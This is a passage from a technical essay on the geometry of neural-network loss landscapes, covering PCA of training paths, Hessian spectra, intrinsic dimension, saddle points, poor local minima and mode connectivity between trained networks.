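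These shares weaken a common reading of PCA plots, that training paths are very low-dimensional. Li and colleagues drew that conclusion because their planes captured 40% to 90% of the variation. For a random walk, the plane would capture about 76%, even though the walk moves in a new dimension at every step.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with real training by recording the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, while it trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. In the middle of training, its PCA curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component accounted for more of the variation than it would in a random walk, especially towards the end, which suggests that the weights drifted steadily in one direction. Training is therefore not a random walk, but a smooth PCA curve is poor evidence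 of that.

PCA plots carry information where they depart from the standard curve. Examples are the extra variation in the first component of ResNet-50 and the kinks that Li and colleagues saw in some of their paths when they cut the learning rate. Chatzimichailidis and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the plots useless on the grounds that they always show the same path.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk in a bowl, which resembles training with noisy gradients near a minimum. Suppose each step moves the weights a fraction α of the way to the bottom and then adds a random kick of length 1. In many dimensions the kick is almost perpendicular to the line to the bottom, so it adds about 1 to the squared distance r². The distance settles where the pull and the kicks balance:

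r² = (1 − α)²r² + 1, which gives r = 1/√(α(2 − α)).

For α = 0.01, the weights stay about seven kick lengths from the bottom. A jittering ball in a two-dimensional bowl passes close to the lowest point again and again. In a very high-dimensional bowl, it wanders over a thin shell and in practice never returns to the middle, although the pull toward the bottom is just as strong. This fits the river-valley account, in which the weights sink to the floor only once the learning rate falls, but a drawing of a ball at rest in a bowl misleads about where noisy training spends its time. If the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the flattest directions eventually dominate the PCA plot, which then shows very little of the steep walls.

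### An older dispute in evolutionary biology

Biologists had a similar argument about pictures of evolution. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright described fitness as a surface over the combinations of genes, with peaks for well-adapted combinations and valleys between them. He asked how a population could get from a low peak to a higher one when natural selection opposes every step down, and suggested that chance could carry small, partly isolated groups across a valley. Wright knew that his two-dimensional drawing stood for a space with thousands of dimensions. From the 1990s, Sergey Gavrilets argued that the drawing had made the problem look harder than it was. With thousands of genes, every combination has thousands of neighbours one mutation away. If each combination is independently viable with a small probability that is somewhat higher than one divided by the number of neighbours,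 most viable combinations belong to a single connected network that extends through the whole space. A population can travel far along this network by going around the unfit combinations instead of crossing a valley. Gavrilets called such landscapes "holey" because the unfit combinations are like holes in a nearly level surface. The simplest version of this calculation assigns viability at random, but real neighbours share almost all their genes and tend to have similar fitness.

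## The case that counting dimensions misleads too

People often make an argument like Gavrilets's about neural networks, that with billions of directions to choose from, one surely leads down or around the barrier. Others draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same number, that billions of things would all have to go right at once. Both arguments multiply probabilities as if each direction were independent of the others.

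Suppose each of a billion directions has a one-in-a-million chance of leading down. If the directions are independent, the chance that none leads down is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Now suppose the same billion directions fall into 100 independent groups, and the directions in each group either all lead down or none do. If each direction still has a one-in-a-million chance of leading down, the chance that none does is 99.99%.

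The independence assumption is rarely checked. Arguments that poor local minima must be rare in high dimensions, which the next section examines, take this assumption from the physics of disordered magnets. Huang and Deng note that it remains unverified for practical networks.

The two-weight network shows how counting dimensions can mislead. At (1, 1), changing either weight alone raises the loss, with a curvature of 1. Someone who tested the weights one at a time would conclude that the network has to meet two conditions. But raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss almost unchanged. The loss depends only on the product of the weights, so the network has to meet only one condition, w₁w₂ = 1.

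### The measured curvatures

The Hessian shows how unequal the directions are around a given point. Multiplying it by a vector v takes only two gradient computations, one a small distance h ahead and one the same distance behind:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ − hv)] / 2h.

The Lanczos method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by H, each time keeping only the part perpendicular to all the earlier vectors. After m steps, the results form an m-by-m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. The largest and smallest are the most accurate. Each of the others represents a group of eigenvalues, whose size the method also estimates. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) used products of this kind to estimate the spectrum, the full range of eigenvalues, for networks with more than ten million weights.

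The Hessian of an image classifier's loss usually has about as many large eigenvalues as there are image classes, and a bulk of eigenvalues near zero. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports nine large eigenvalues in one classifier, the largest about 62,000 times the size of those in the bulk. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) reports that the method used to measure the eigenvalues cannot distinguish most of the bulk from zero.

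Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, looked further into the bulk of the spectrum for a language model with 168 million weights. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory for each saved copy of the model, and could detect eigenvalues a million times smaller than the largest. The spectrum often began with about as many large eigenvalues as there were tokens in the model's vocabulary (8,192 words and pieces of words). Most of these came from the layer that scores the possible next tokens. After that, the eigenvalues shrank gradually, roughly in proportion to their rank raised to the power −0.65. By this rule, the ten-millionth eigenvalue is still about a twentieth of the hundred-thousandth. There is no obvious place to stop counting, so the spectrum does not provide a "true" number of dimensions.

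Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues in the largest model measured so far, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. They call the result only indicative because they did not know what data or methods OpenAI used to train it.

They also tested whether the layers of a network act separately. In a language model with 0.6 billion weights, they chose a random direction and computed how the slopes in one layer change when every layer moves along it, then repeated the computation moving only that layer. The two changes would match if the layers were independent, but their difference was on average 94% as large as the change from moving every layer, and the cosine between the two changes was 0.31. In a model with 1.3 billion weights that they had trained further on computer code, the cosine was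 close to zero.

The principal directions of the Hessian do not interact in this way at the point where it is measured, but the Hessian changes once the weights move. Meterez and colleagues tested how long a fixed set of curvatures remains useful by replacing the loss with a bowl-shaped quadratic approximation and training on that. Near the end of training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss well for up to a tenth of the full run. When they started from a copy of the network saved a tenth of the way through training, the approximation failed almost immediately.

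### How many random directions are enough

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* introduced a way to measure how many conditions a network has to meet. Its toy problem has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. From any solution, the weights can move in 990 perpendicular directions without raising the loss. The intrinsic dimension is the remaining 10, which is also the number of conditions. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) builds its definition on the same quantity, which mathematicians call the co-dimension of the set of solutions.

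Nobody can do this subtraction for a real network, so the experiment estimates the answer by restricting training. It starts from random weights θ₀ and draws d random directions, which form the columns of a matrix P. The weights are then

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training adjusts only z, while θ₀ and P stay fixed. The experimenters repeat this with larger and larger d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of one trained in the ordinary way.

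About 750 directions, or 0.4% of the total, were enough to train a handwritten-digit classifier with 199,210 weights. Across 20 networks of different shapes, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Almost every extra weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions.

| Task and network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension | Share |
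|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| Playing the video game Pong | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected network | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| Digits with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |
| ImageNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |

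The last two rows show that a low intrinsic dimension is not a general property of networks. Random labels leave no pattern to learn, so the network had to memorise each one, which took 3.8 numbers per label. When the experimenters required the full performance of ordinary training instead of 90% of it, the intrinsic dimension varied widely and was sometimes almost as high as the number of weights.

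### Where the threshold comes from

In three-dimensional space, a random line almost certainly misses another line, but a random plane almost certainly hits it. In general, a random flat set with d dimensions meets one with s dimensions only if d + s is at least the dimension D of the whole space. In the toy problem, s is 990, so ten random directions are enough.

The low-loss region of a real network is neither flat nor endless. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, therefore replace s with a measure of how large the region looks from the starting point. They project it onto a sphere around the start, much as the moon appears on the night sky, and average the width of the projection over random directions. The square of this width, w², plays the part of a dimension. By a theorem of Yehoram Gordon, d random directions almost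 certainly miss the region if d + w² is well below D. If d + w² is above D, they almost certainly hit it, provided that the projection is convex, which need not be true of a real network. The threshold is then

d* = D − w².

For a bowl with principal curvatures κᵢ, Larsen and colleagues estimate that w² is at least about

Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²), with rᵢ = √(2ε/κᵢ).

Here R is the distance from the start to the bottom, and rᵢ is how far one can move from the bottom along direction i before the loss exceeds the target ε. A nearly level direction adds almost 1 to the sum, and a steep one adds almost nothing. For example, a bowl might have 100 directions with curvature 1,000 and 900 with curvature 0.001, with a target loss of 0.1. When R is 1, the threshold is at most about 105, close to the number of steep directions. When R is 10, the bound rises to 400, although the bowl is the same.

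The experiments followed this pattern. Training the network normally for a few steps before restricting it lowered the number of random directions needed for high accuracy, just as the moon would fill more of the sky if we were closer to it. Stricter accuracy targets raised the number.

The figure of 750 dimensions for the digit classifier depends on how the directions are chosen, so it is not a fixed property of the network. Each random direction changes all of the weights, and almost any other 750 directions would have worked as well. When Larsen and colleagues took the main directions of a completed training run and trained again within them, 20 to 60 were enough for full accuracy. But they could find those directions only by first training the whole network.

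### Thirteen numbers in a language model

The figures are even smaller for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa by adjusting it along 200 random directions. The model reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer directions.

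In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.6 billion weights to solve school mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. Adjusting 13 numbers raised its score from 76% to 91%, and adjusting 120 raised it to 95%. When they trained it to imitate written solutions instead, adjusting 13 numbers raised its score only to 83%. They suggest that imitation forces a model to store many irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward carries little information beyond whether the answer was right.

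The fifteen-point gain may be overstated, because in another of their comparisons the model already scored 88.2% on the same problems before the extra training. Harder tests support the result better. The average score over six sets of problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 numbers were trained, and to 55.2% when all the weights were. But Morris and colleagues built the 13 directions from the strongest directions in the model's existing weight matrices rather than choosing them at random, so the directions depended heavily on earlier training. Their result measures how little has to change in a model that can nearly do the task, which is very different from the number of dimensions needed to learn language and mathematics in the first place.

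### Does training stay in a tiny subspace?

If a few directions are much steeper than the rest, training may take place almost entirely within them. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found evidence for this in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. They tracked the gradient in several image classifiers and compared it with the steepest principal directions, one for each class. After a short period of training, nearly all of the gradient lay in the subspace that these ten or so directions span, and that subspace changed little over hundreds of steps.

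How much a small step lowers the loss depends on the length of the gradient, so if nearly all of the gradient lies in the subspace, a step that keeps only that part should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues tentatively concluded that gradient descent happens mostly in the subspace. If so, the billions of other dimensions would hardly matter, and a low-dimensional picture of training would be nearly accurate.

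Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small networks with SGD until more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the steep subspace. When they then kept only the part of each step inside that subspace, which they recomputed every time, training stopped making progress. Using only the small remainder of each step instead lowered the loss as well as ordinary SGD did. The networks still had plenty to learn at the 95% point, since the image classifier was only about 53% accurate.

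Their explanation uses the loss ½(1000x² + y²), a river valley with steep walls along x and a gently sloping floor along y. SGD soon brings x close to zero, but noise keeps pushing it away. Suppose x is 0.01 and y is 1. The slope is 10 along x and 1 along y, so the gradient points almost entirely along x. Yet moving x to zero would lower the loss by only 0.05, while moving y to zero, along the valley floor, would lower it by 0.5. Gur-Ari and colleagues' calculation is correct for a single step, but the noise that follows undoes the gain. When Song, Ahn and Yun switched to exact gradients with a small step size, the alignment with the steep directions quickly disappeared.

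The result also held when Song, Ahn and Yun trained with momentum and with Adam, and *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found it when several machines share the training. In the language model that Meterez and colleagues studied, the loss still to be removed was also spread widely over the gentle directions. If the pattern they measured held across the whole spectrum, the steepest 1% of directions would account for only about 2% of that loss.

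The steep directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained networks without steps in these directions from the start. The networks often matched or beat ordinary SGD in accuracy, but the loss frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) also found that the size of the steps in the steep directions mainly affects stability, and that larger steps in the other directions speed up training.

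Training could still depend on a small subspace of some other kind. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorted directions by how a small change in the starting weights affects the final ones. In most directions, the change was almost the same after training, and a network confined to those directions could not learn. A network confined to about 750 to 1,000 of the remaining directions trained nearly as well as usual. Low-dimensional accounts of training can therefore be right, but the steepness of a direction is a poor guide to whether training needs it.

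An argument from the number of dimensions depends on which directions the process takes and whether they are independent. Counting random directions is appropriate when the changes are random, as they were when Chen and colleagues shifted every weight of a language model without harming it. Training follows the data and the loss, so it can find a rare direction that random changes would almost never hit, or fail to use a common one. Independence also matters for the claim, discussed later, that an aligned AI would have to satisfy a million separate conditions. If one underlying fact settles many of those conditions together, the exponent in the probability calculation should be smaller than a million.

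## Does training get trapped? Local minima and saddle points

Large networks tend to reach about the same performance from many different random starting weights, as Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) note in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. A ball rolling over real hills usually stops in the first hollow it reaches, which is rarely the lowest. If training worked like this, most networks would end with a high loss, in whichever poor local minimum lay near their starting weights. A well-known explanation for why they don't is that a surface with very many dimensions has hardly any poor local minima, because a minimum has to curve upward in every direction at once.

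### The odds against a minimum

With one weight, the loss is a curve, and almost every critical point on a random curve is either a minimum or a maximum. With N weights, a critical point has N curvatures, the eigenvalues of the Hessian. If none of them is zero, the point is a minimum only when all N are positive. If each sign were an independent coin flip, the chance of a minimum would be 2⁻ᴺ, which is 1 in 1,024 for 10 weights and about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ for a million.

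The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, which makes it even less likely that all of them are positive. For example, suppose a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix has s + d and s − d on the diagonal and c in the other two places, where s, d and c are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal spread. Its eigenvalues are s + √(d² + c²) and s − √(d² + c²). Both are positive only if s is larger than √(d² + c²), so the point (s, d, c) must lie inside a cone whose sides are at 45 degrees to the positive s-axis. This cone contains 14.6% of all directions, so both eigenvalues are positive with probability 14.6%, compared with 25% if their signs were independent coin flips.

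The gap widens quickly with size. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, treat the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line, which repel one another while a spring pulls each of them towards zero. Making every eigenvalue positive means squeezing all N charges into half the line. Every pair resists, and the number of pairs grows like N². For large N, the chance is about

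exp(−(ln 3 / 4) · N²) ≈ exp(−0.275 N²).

For N = 10, the formula gives roughly one in a trillion. This is only approximate because the formula leaves out sizeable corrections that grow in proportion to N. It is probably too high, since at N = 2 the formula gives 33% and the true answer is 14.6%.

### Low points have fewer ways down

This tiny number doesn't hold for the critical points of a surface, as Bray and Dean (2006) show in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*. They studied Gaussian random fields, which are random surfaces whose heights follow a joint normal distribution and look statistically the same everywhere. Physicists use them as models of glasses and disordered magnets. At a critical point of such a surface, the distribution of the eigenvalues has the shape of a semicircle. Squeezing the semicircle is as improbable as before, but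 a shift of the whole semicircle towards positive or negative values is much less improbable.

How far it slides depends on the height of the point. At the surface's average height, the semicircle is centred on zero and half of the principal directions lead down. At lower points it sits further towards the positive side. Below a certain critical height all of it is positive, and nearly every critical point is a minimum. Just above that height, the share of directions that lead down is about

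0.60 · δ^(3/2),

where δ is the remaining distance to the critical height, as a fraction of the distance from the average height. A critical point nine tenths of the way down has δ = 0.1, so about 1.9% of its directions still lead down. In a space of a million dimensions, that is 19,000 ways to go lower.

Bray and Dean's formulas also imply that minima make up about e⁻ᴺ of all critical points, a share between the two earlier estimates.

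| Model | Chance that every curvature is positive | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | 2⁻ᴺ | 1 in 1,024 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Critical point of a Gaussian field | about e⁻ᴺ | 1 in 22,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Gaussian random matrix | about exp(−0.275 N²) | 1 in a trillion | 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ |

The rarity of minima does not keep training from ending at one. Gradient descent almost never ends at a saddle, however many there are, so it will find a minimum even if minima are a tiny share of the critical points. That tiny share can still be an enormous number, since the number of critical points can grow exponentially with N. The link between height and index is what matters for training, because it implies that the minima are low.

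Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) applied this argument to neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. They concluded that local minima with a loss far above the lowest possible are exponentially rare, and that saddle points are the real obstacle to training. This is slightly stronger than the result of Bray and Dean, in whose model most minima lie near one height whatever the size of the region, while larger regions contain deeper points. So a typical minimum, though far below the average height, may still be well above the lowest one.

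In *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) find three regimes, depending on how fast the volume of the region considered grows with the number of dimensions. Critical points form layers by height and index in only one regime. Nobody knows which regime, if any, resembles the part of parameter space that training explores.

### The search for critical points in real networks

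Dauphin and colleagues tested the link between loss and index on small networks, using MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They needed to find saddles as well as minima, and gradient descent moves away from saddles, so they used Newton's method. It divides the slope along each principal direction by the curvature, keeping the curvature's sign, which lets it move toward saddles. On the surface x² − y², it goes from any starting point to the saddle at (0, 0) in one step.

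For the digits, they ran 200 searches. Half started from weights saved during training, with a little random noise added, and half from random weights. For the photographs, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes through the data and searched for a critical point near each. In both cases the results lay along a narrow curve, with the share of downward directions rising as the loss rose. The eigenvalues also shifted towards negative values as the loss rose, but they did not form a semicircle because a great many were close to zero.

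A second experiment suggested that networks that seem stuck may not be in a minimum. Dauphin and colleagues trained a network with seven hidden layers to compress and reconstruct digits, and SGD stalled at an error of 1.0. They switched to a version of Newton's method that divides the gradient by the size of the curvature and ignores the curvature's sign, so that it moves quickly away from saddles. The error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. There was therefore a way down from where SGD stalled, but a saddle may not have caused the stall, because the same method also speeds up movement along a gently sloping valley floor.

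Frye and colleagues later questioned whether the searches had found critical points in the first place. A search of this kind tries to bring the slope to zero, and it can fail at a place where the slope is small but no longer changing. Their example includes the curve

f(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x, with slope x³ − 6x + 9.

The slope is zero only at x = −3, but a search that starts at x = 2 and keeps reducing the slope will stop at x = √2, where the slope is still 3.3 and any small step increases it. The search is then stuck in a poor local minimum of the slope, not of the loss. Frye and colleagues call such points gradient-flat. They are common because a network's Hessian has many near-zero eigenvalues.

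They ran 100 searches with a more reliable form of Newton's method, on a small network that reconstructs 4-by-4-pixel images of digits. Only 14% of the searches reached a likely critical point. Another 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended at neither. When they plotted loss against index for the most gradient-flat points on each search's path, they still got the familiar rising curve. The few likely critical points did not follow this curve. All of them had a low index and the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero.

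The curve can appear whether or not a search finds critical points, so it is weak evidence for a theory about them. Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the slope had to be for them to count a point as critical, so it is hard to say what they found. The curve may still describe something real about the nearly level places where training slows down. But it cannot show that poor minima are absent, and Frye and colleagues found one in a network with more weights than it needed to fit its data.

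### Poor minima at any width

The random surfaces in these arguments have no special places or directions, but a network's loss has a lot of structure, so the signs of its curvatures may not be independent.

A simple case comes from Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*. Each unit of the network multiplies the input by a weight wᵢ, squares the result and multiplies it by an output weight αᵢ. The network adds up the results. Give it the input 1 and ask for the output 1, and the loss is

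L = ½(1 − α₁w₁² − α₂w₂² − … − αᵣwᵣ²)².

When every wᵢ is 0 and every αᵢ is −1, the output is 0 and the loss is ½. After any small change, the output weights are still negative, and squares are never negative, so the output stays at 0 or drops below it. No small step lowers the loss, so this is a local minimum, although the network could reach a loss of zero with a single unit. With a million units, the Hessian at this point has a million eigenvalues equal to 2, a million equal to 0 and none below 0. By the coin-flip argument, a point like this should practically never occur. Arjevani and colleagues prove the general version for any number of inputs, any even power and arbitrarily wide networks.

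Gradient descent can end up there. In the limit of very small steps, αᵢ² − wᵢ²/2 stays constant for each unit. A one-unit network that starts at α = −1 and w = 0.5 has the constant 0.875, so α can never reach zero and so stays negative. Training takes the network to α ≈ −0.935 and w = 0, where it stays. Starting points that lead to failure fill a region of positive volume.

The trap exists, but training a wide network avoids it because the starting weights are very unlikely to fall in this region by chance. In this example, one unit with a positive output weight is enough to escape, provided its wᵢ is not exactly zero. If the output weights start with random signs, the chance that all of 1,000 units start on the wrong side is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This calculation also treats signs as coin flips, but here they are the starting signs, which really are independent.

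The example also shows that, unlike the floor of a valley, a poor local minimum need not be surrounded by higher ground. At this minimum every wᵢ is zero, so the loss does not depend on the output weights at all. One could therefore move α₁ from −1 to 1 without changing the loss, and then raise w₁ to bring the loss down to zero. Gradient descent does not find this route because the minimum lies on a level plateau, and the slope along it is zero. Arjevani and colleagues reserve the term "spurious valley" for a low region that one cannot leave for a global minimum without climbing, and a sufficiently wide network of the kind they study has none.

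Poor minima occur with ReLU units as well as squared units. A ReLU unit turns negative inputs into zero, so a whole layer can output zero for every example. Small changes to the layers before it then have no effect, so those layers receive no slope. Frye and colleagues point out that careful starting weights avoid this, and they cite a proof that poor minima exist for almost all architectures and datasets. By contrast, deep linear networks like the two-weight network have no poor local minima under squared error, because every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. These proofs don't show how often ordinary training reaches a poor minimum.

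### Plateaus as stages of learning

Gradient descent eventually escapes saddles, but this can take a long time. If the two-weight network starts at (w, w) with w very small, each weight at first grows in proportion to its own size. With time measured as the step size multiplied by the number of steps, the weights take about 6.4 units to grow from 0.001 to 0.5, and about 13.3 units to reach 0.5 from 0.000001. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle at the origin therefore only roughly doubles the time.

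Adding a third weight, so that the output is w₁w₂w₃, makes the saddle much flatter. Near it, the loss falls with the cube of the distance from the saddle, rather than the square as with two weights. Mathematicians say that the two-weight saddle has order 1 and the three-weight saddle has order 2. With three weights, each weight near the origin grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so growing from 0.001 to 0.5 now takes about 1,000 units of time, and growing from 0.000001 takes about a million.

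After leaving one saddle, a network may approach another. Suppose that two separate pairs of weights have to produce the outputs 3 and 1, so that the loss is

½(3 − a₁b₁)² + ½(1 − a₂b₂)².

If all four weights start at 0.001, the loss begins at about 5. The first pair grows three times as fast as the second and is halfway to its target after 2.5 units of time. The loss then levels off near 0.5 at a saddle, because the first pair has reached its target while the second is still close to zero. The second pair gets halfway only after 6.9 units, and the loss then drops to zero. Someone who stopped watching at 5 units would probably conclude that training had settled in a poor minimum.

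*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) describes this staircase as learning in stages. At each saddle, the network has found the best fit it can achieve with a very simple structure. It then escapes in a direction that adds a little complexity, and it stops once the structure is complex enough to fit the data. Researchers first worked this out for linear networks, which learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later.

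Bantzis and colleagues prove a similar result for how deep ReLU networks leave their first saddle, at the origin. Along the fastest way out, the weights in the deeper layers are close to rank one, so each of these layers passes on essentially a single signal. A few early layers can be more complex. The proof covers only this first saddle, and they conjecture that later ones follow the same pattern. The proof also assumes very small starting weights. With larger ones, a wide network can train in a different regime, where the loss is nearly convex along the training path and saddles have little effect.

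In this account, a plateau is a normal part of learning, and the order in which a network passes the saddles affects what kind of solution it finds.

### A way down that training cannot use

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest answer so far to how much a saddle point can slow training. They study tree tensor networks, in which information flows from the leaves of a tree to its root. Each node takes a short list of numbers from each of its children, multiplies the entries together in every combination, and passes weighted sums of the products to its parent. If no node has more than one child, there is nothing to multiply and the result is a deep linear network.

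The multiplication allows these networks to compute logical formulas. The pair (1, 0) represents the bit 0, and the pair (0, 1) represents the bit 1. A node that receives two such pairs and sends one has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 weights, and setting each weight to 0 or 1 can make it compute AND, OR or any other gate with two inputs. For example, a tree of 63 nodes with 504 weights in total can compute the parity of 64 bits exactly, meaning whether the number of ones is odd.

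Furman and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum if it has minimum norm, meaning that no other setting of the weights computes the same function with a smaller sum of squares. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) has minimum norm but (10, 0.1) does not. The condition is mild because gradient descent with very small steps preserves minimum norm if the starting weights have it, and weight decay pushes other starting weights towards it exponentially fast. Even without minimum norm, a continuous path leads from every imperfect setting to a lower loss without the loss ever rising, so these surfaces have no bad valleys. Furman and colleagues checked the theorem on local minima with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

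The theorem assumes squared error, an average over all possible inputs, a network without loops and a target that the network can represent. To show why minimum norm also matters, Furman and colleagues construct a poor minimum in a tree with three leaves. The network has learned two of the three parts of its target, and unnecessary weights link the missing part to the other two, so any step toward building the missing part causes errors elsewhere. If the squared size of those errors is S, the step reduces the loss by an amount at most proportional to S^(3/2), which for small S is less than the loss the errors add. The squared norm at this minimum is 14, although 8 is enough to represent the same function.

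So there are no bad valleys for any target the network can represent, but gradient descent still can't learn some of these targets efficiently. Suppose the answer is the parity of some of the bits, and the network has to discover which ones. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so averages over the data give almost no information about which parity is right. The computer scientist Michael Kearns proved that no method that relies on such averages, measured with limited precision, can learn every parity in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of bits. Gradient descent is such a method, because it uses the data only through average slopes. Other researchers have extended the result to SGD, within limits on the batch size and on the precision of the slopes. The theorem guarantees that some parities are hard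 but doesn't identify which.

Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles may be the obstacle if poor minima are not. They show that every critical point other than a global minimum occurs where the network uses only part of its capacity. For the parity of all n bits, they examine the point where every weight is ½ and the network's output is split equally between the two answers for every input.

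The network can improve on this only if all n/2 leaves and the root change together. A leaf whose weights are all ½ sends the same output for every input, so the network loses the two bits that leaf receives, and the parity of the remaining bits doesn't help predict the parity of the whole. The root's output doesn't depend on its inputs either. If each of these nodes changes by a small amount t, the improvement is at most proportional to t^(n/2 + 1), so the saddle has order at least n/2. Numerical checks with 4 and 8 bits suggest that the true order is n − 2.

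With 64 bits, the loss near this point falls no faster than the 33rd power of the distance from it. If the loss fell exactly that fast along one direction and training started 0.1 away, leaving the saddle would take about 10²⁸ units of time. With 16 bits, the power is 9, and leaving would take about 160,000 units.

The noise in SGD can free a network from a true local minimum, but the expected escape time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. If that ratio is 10, the leading factor is about 22,000. Doubling the batch size halves the noise strength and raises the factor to about 485 million. This is why Furman and colleagues regard the absence of bad valleys as a real advantage. A flat saddle has no barrier to cross, but noise has to produce by chance a change to 33 nodes that work together, and until it does, the slope gives almost no guidance.

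The link between the saddle and the difficulty of parity is still a proposal. Furman and colleagues prove that the saddle exists and is very flat, but not that training from ordinary starting weights comes near it. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on that link. The same theorem about minima covers both easy and hard targets, so poor local minima cannot explain why some targets are hard for these networks. There is a route that never goes uphill from any imperfect setting of the 504 weights, but for some parities gradient descent would need an impractical number of steps to follow one.

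## Are separately trained networks in separate valleys?

Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data but starting from different random weights, usually reach about the same loss with very different final weights. The loss is usually high along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, so each run seems to end in its own valley.

For the two-weight network this is correct. Any continuous path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a point where one of the weights is zero, so the output is zero and the loss is ½. Adding a second unit makes it possible to avoid this rise in loss. The output is now a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, with the target still 1, and the weights are written in the order (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂). The straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) still runs through the origin, where the loss is ½, but another path avoids it. First, a₂ rises to 1, which doesn't change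 the output because b₂ is zero. Then b₁ falls to 0 while b₂ rises to 1 at the same rate, so the output stays at 1. The first unit now contributes nothing, so a₁ can move from 1 to −1 without changing the output. Finally, b₁ moves to −1 while b₂ returns to 0 at the same rate, and then a₂ returns to 0. The loss is zero along the whole path, so these two solutions are in separate valleys only if the network has no spare unit.

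### Bending the path

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, looked for such detours between real networks. They took two trained networks, θ₁ and θ₂, and placed a third point m halfway between them. The path runs straight from θ₁ to m and then straight from m to θ₂:

φ(t) = (1 − 2t)θ₁ + 2t·m for t from 0 to ½,

φ(t) = (2 − 2t)m + (2t − 1)θ₂ for t from ½ to 1.

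They then trained m while keeping the two ends fixed. At each step they picked a random t, computed the slope of the loss at φ(t), and moved m to lower the loss there. Over many steps this lowers the average loss along the path. They also tried a smooth curve, (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)m + t²θ₂, which bends toward m.

The table gives the highest training loss they found on each kind of path, including a penalty on large weights.

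| Network and data | At the ends | Straight line | Smooth curve | Chain with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.018 | 0.66 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90% on the straight line between the two networks, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. On the chain, which was 1.8 times as long, it never exceeded 7.3%, compared with about 7% at the ends. There are evidently many such routes, because when Garipov and colleagues trained a second chain between the same two networks, its bend was 29.6 units from the first chain's bend, although the networks themselves were only 50 units apart.

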